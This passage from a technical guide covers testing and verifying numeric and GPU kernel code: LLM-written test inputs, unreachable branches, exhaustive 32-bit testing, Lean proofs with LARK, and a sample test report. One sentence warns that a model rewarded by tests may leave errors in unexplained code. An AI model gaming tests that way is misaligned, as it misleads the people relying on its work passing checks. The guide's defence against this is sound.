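A language model writes more effective test inputs when its prompt describes what to look for. Du and colleagues had models write inputs for 1,154 planted faults that KernelBench's random inputs had missed. With only a general warning about subtle bugs, a model exposed 42.9% of them. When the prompt also described which kinds of fault tend to escape and how large the inputs could safely be, the model exposed 61.0%, though it wrote more tests. Showing a model some of the altered code gave 57.3%, perhaps because its tests followed those examples too closely.

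If any step reveals a real error, the programmer should fix it and the tester should rerun the earlier tests, because the fix could introduce another error.

### Branches that no test reaches

Some guards may never have been true by the time the budget runs out. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) lists possible reasons: the testers forgot a requirement, the requirements are too vague, or the code is unreachable. According to *Towards exhaustive branch coverage with PathCrawler* (2021), safety standards often require tests of all reachable code and a justification for the rest. The coverage report alone can't provide that justification because, as *NEUROTESTGEN* points out, a tool such as JaCoCo doesn't distinguish unreachable branches from reachable ones that the tests missed.

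The best outcome is a proof that no input can reach the branch. *Towards Efficient Data-flow Test Data Generation* (2018) describes the standard approach, which collects the conditions for reaching the code and shows that they have no solution. Suppose the multiplication routine contained the line `if (x > M + 3) x -= M;`. For any 64-bit product, the first fold gives at most 5 × 2³¹ − 2. The high part is then at most 4, and when it is 4, the low part is at most 2³¹ − 2. The second fold adds the two parts, so x never exceeds M + 3 and the subtraction never runs.

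Some proofs cover only part of the program's behaviour. The method in *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (2012) shows that code is unreachable within a fixed number of loop repetitions, so a run with more repetitions might still reach it. A proof that relies on the input contract also stops applying if someone widens the contract.

Deleting the branch is often better, even when a proof exists. If the guard only selects a faster method, the fallback takes over and the program loses no correct behaviour.

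If the branch seems necessary but nobody can reach it or prove it unreachable, the tester should reject the candidate. The author can then supply an input that makes the guard true, or rewrite the code so that others can check it. This matters most when the author is a model whose reward depended on the tests, because errors could survive in any unexplained code the tester accepts.

### Testing every input

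For some functions a tester can try every input instead of choosing among them. Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, compared functions such as the exponential and the sine with a high-precision reference on all 4,278,190,080 finite 32-bit floating-point numbers, so they could report the true worst error for each function. Even at a million comparisons a second, this takes about 71 minutes per function.

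Exhaustive testing finds errors that had gone uncorrected for years. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several widely used libraries, including the standard C library on Linux, return incorrectly rounded results for some 32-bit inputs. Its own versions of ten functions round correctly for all 32-bit inputs.

Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ finite 64-bit numbers, so Mikaitis and colleagues could only sample them, and the largest error they found is a lower bound on the true maximum. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about as many possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 580 years.

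Restricting one argument is sometimes enough. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) describes a check of a routine that corrects small rounding errors. The check covers every 32-bit number between 1 and 2, each with eight possible starting errors, or about 67 million cases.

A tester can also rewrite the multiplication routine at a smaller scale and try every input. With the prime m = 31 and six-bit factors, there are only 4,096 pairs, and the faulty comparison gives a wrong answer for 248 of them. This tests the same logic on every carry and boundary possible at that size, but a pass doesn't prove the full-sized routine correct.

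### Machine-checked proof with LARK

A proof can cover every input even when there are too many to run. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves GPU kernels equivalent to PyTorch code. Language models write the proofs, and Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, accepts or rejects them. A language model's mistake can therefore make a proof fail but can't make Lean accept an invalid one.

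LARK first translates the kernel into a mathematical description, using fixed code and no language model. It then requires a proof that no thread writes to a location that another thread is using at the same time. Next, a language model divides the kernel into segments that are easier to reason about, and proves that the segmented version behaves like the original. The last step is to prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch code computes. DIRIGO, by comparison, checks one output position at a time.

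On a benchmark of generated kernels, the model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single operations written in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia processors. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations. Zhang and colleagues also planted 42 faults in correct kernels, and LARK rejected every one. Unlike a failed test, a rejection doesn't always mean the kernel is wrong, because the model may not have found a proof.

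They then tried ten kernels from widely used software for running language models, and proved nine. The tenth, a softmax kernel, reads a neighbouring result while another thread may be writing it. The kernel discards the value, so its output is always correct and no differential test could reveal the conflict.

These proofs take a lot of computation. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens (pieces of text) for each single operation it proved in PTX, and Opus 5.5 read 107 million for each combined kernel.

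They also rest on assumptions that limit what they show:

- All arithmetic is exact. A proof says nothing about rounding or overflow, so a multiplication routine that forgot to compute its product in 64 bits could still pass.
- The array sizes are fixed. A kernel with a special case for one size and a fallback for others needs a separate proof for each.
- The model of memory has no limits, so the proof doesn't rule out writing beyond the end of an array.
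- People must trust the descriptions of the processor and of the PyTorch code. Zhang and colleagues tested both against the real thing, but didn't prove them.

Nine of the ten production kernels also needed small semantic changes, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, before LARK could handle them. The proofs apply to the altered versions, so a proved kernel still needs differential tests for precision and overflow.

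### A model report

LARK attaches a list of its assumptions to every proof, and a test report can do the same. "All 2,903,264 tests passed" would be true of the corrected multiplication routine, but it tells the reader very little. A more useful report would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Multiplication routine with `x >= M` |
| Reference | `(uint64_t)a * b % m` |
| Contract | Any 32-bit a and b, any 32-bit m except 0, outputs exactly equal |
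| Inputs | 903,264 pool combinations, 1 million with m = M and uniform factors, 1 million fully uniform |
| `m == M` true | 1,009,409 tests |
| `m == M` false | 1,893,855 tests |
| x equal to M | 380 tests |
| x greater than M | Reached, for example by a = b = 2³² − 1 |
| Disagreements | None |
| Planted faults | 5 of 5 exposed, and a sixth changes only the speed |
| Failure rate when m = M | Below 3 in a million for uniform factors, with 95% confidence |
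| Unreached branches | None |
| Still unknown | Whether the special case is right for the other 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of factors |

The report should also give the compiler, its settings and the random seeds, so others can repeat the tests. The fallback isn't listed under "still unknown" because it is the same expression as the reference, so their results can't differ.

In this example, a short argument can settle the remaining question. Folding doesn't change the remainder, and after two folds x is at most M + 3. If x is less than M, it is the answer. Otherwise, subtracting M gives the answer, a number from 0 to 3. The last entry could then read "Proved correct for all factors, assuming that the compiler follows the C standard."
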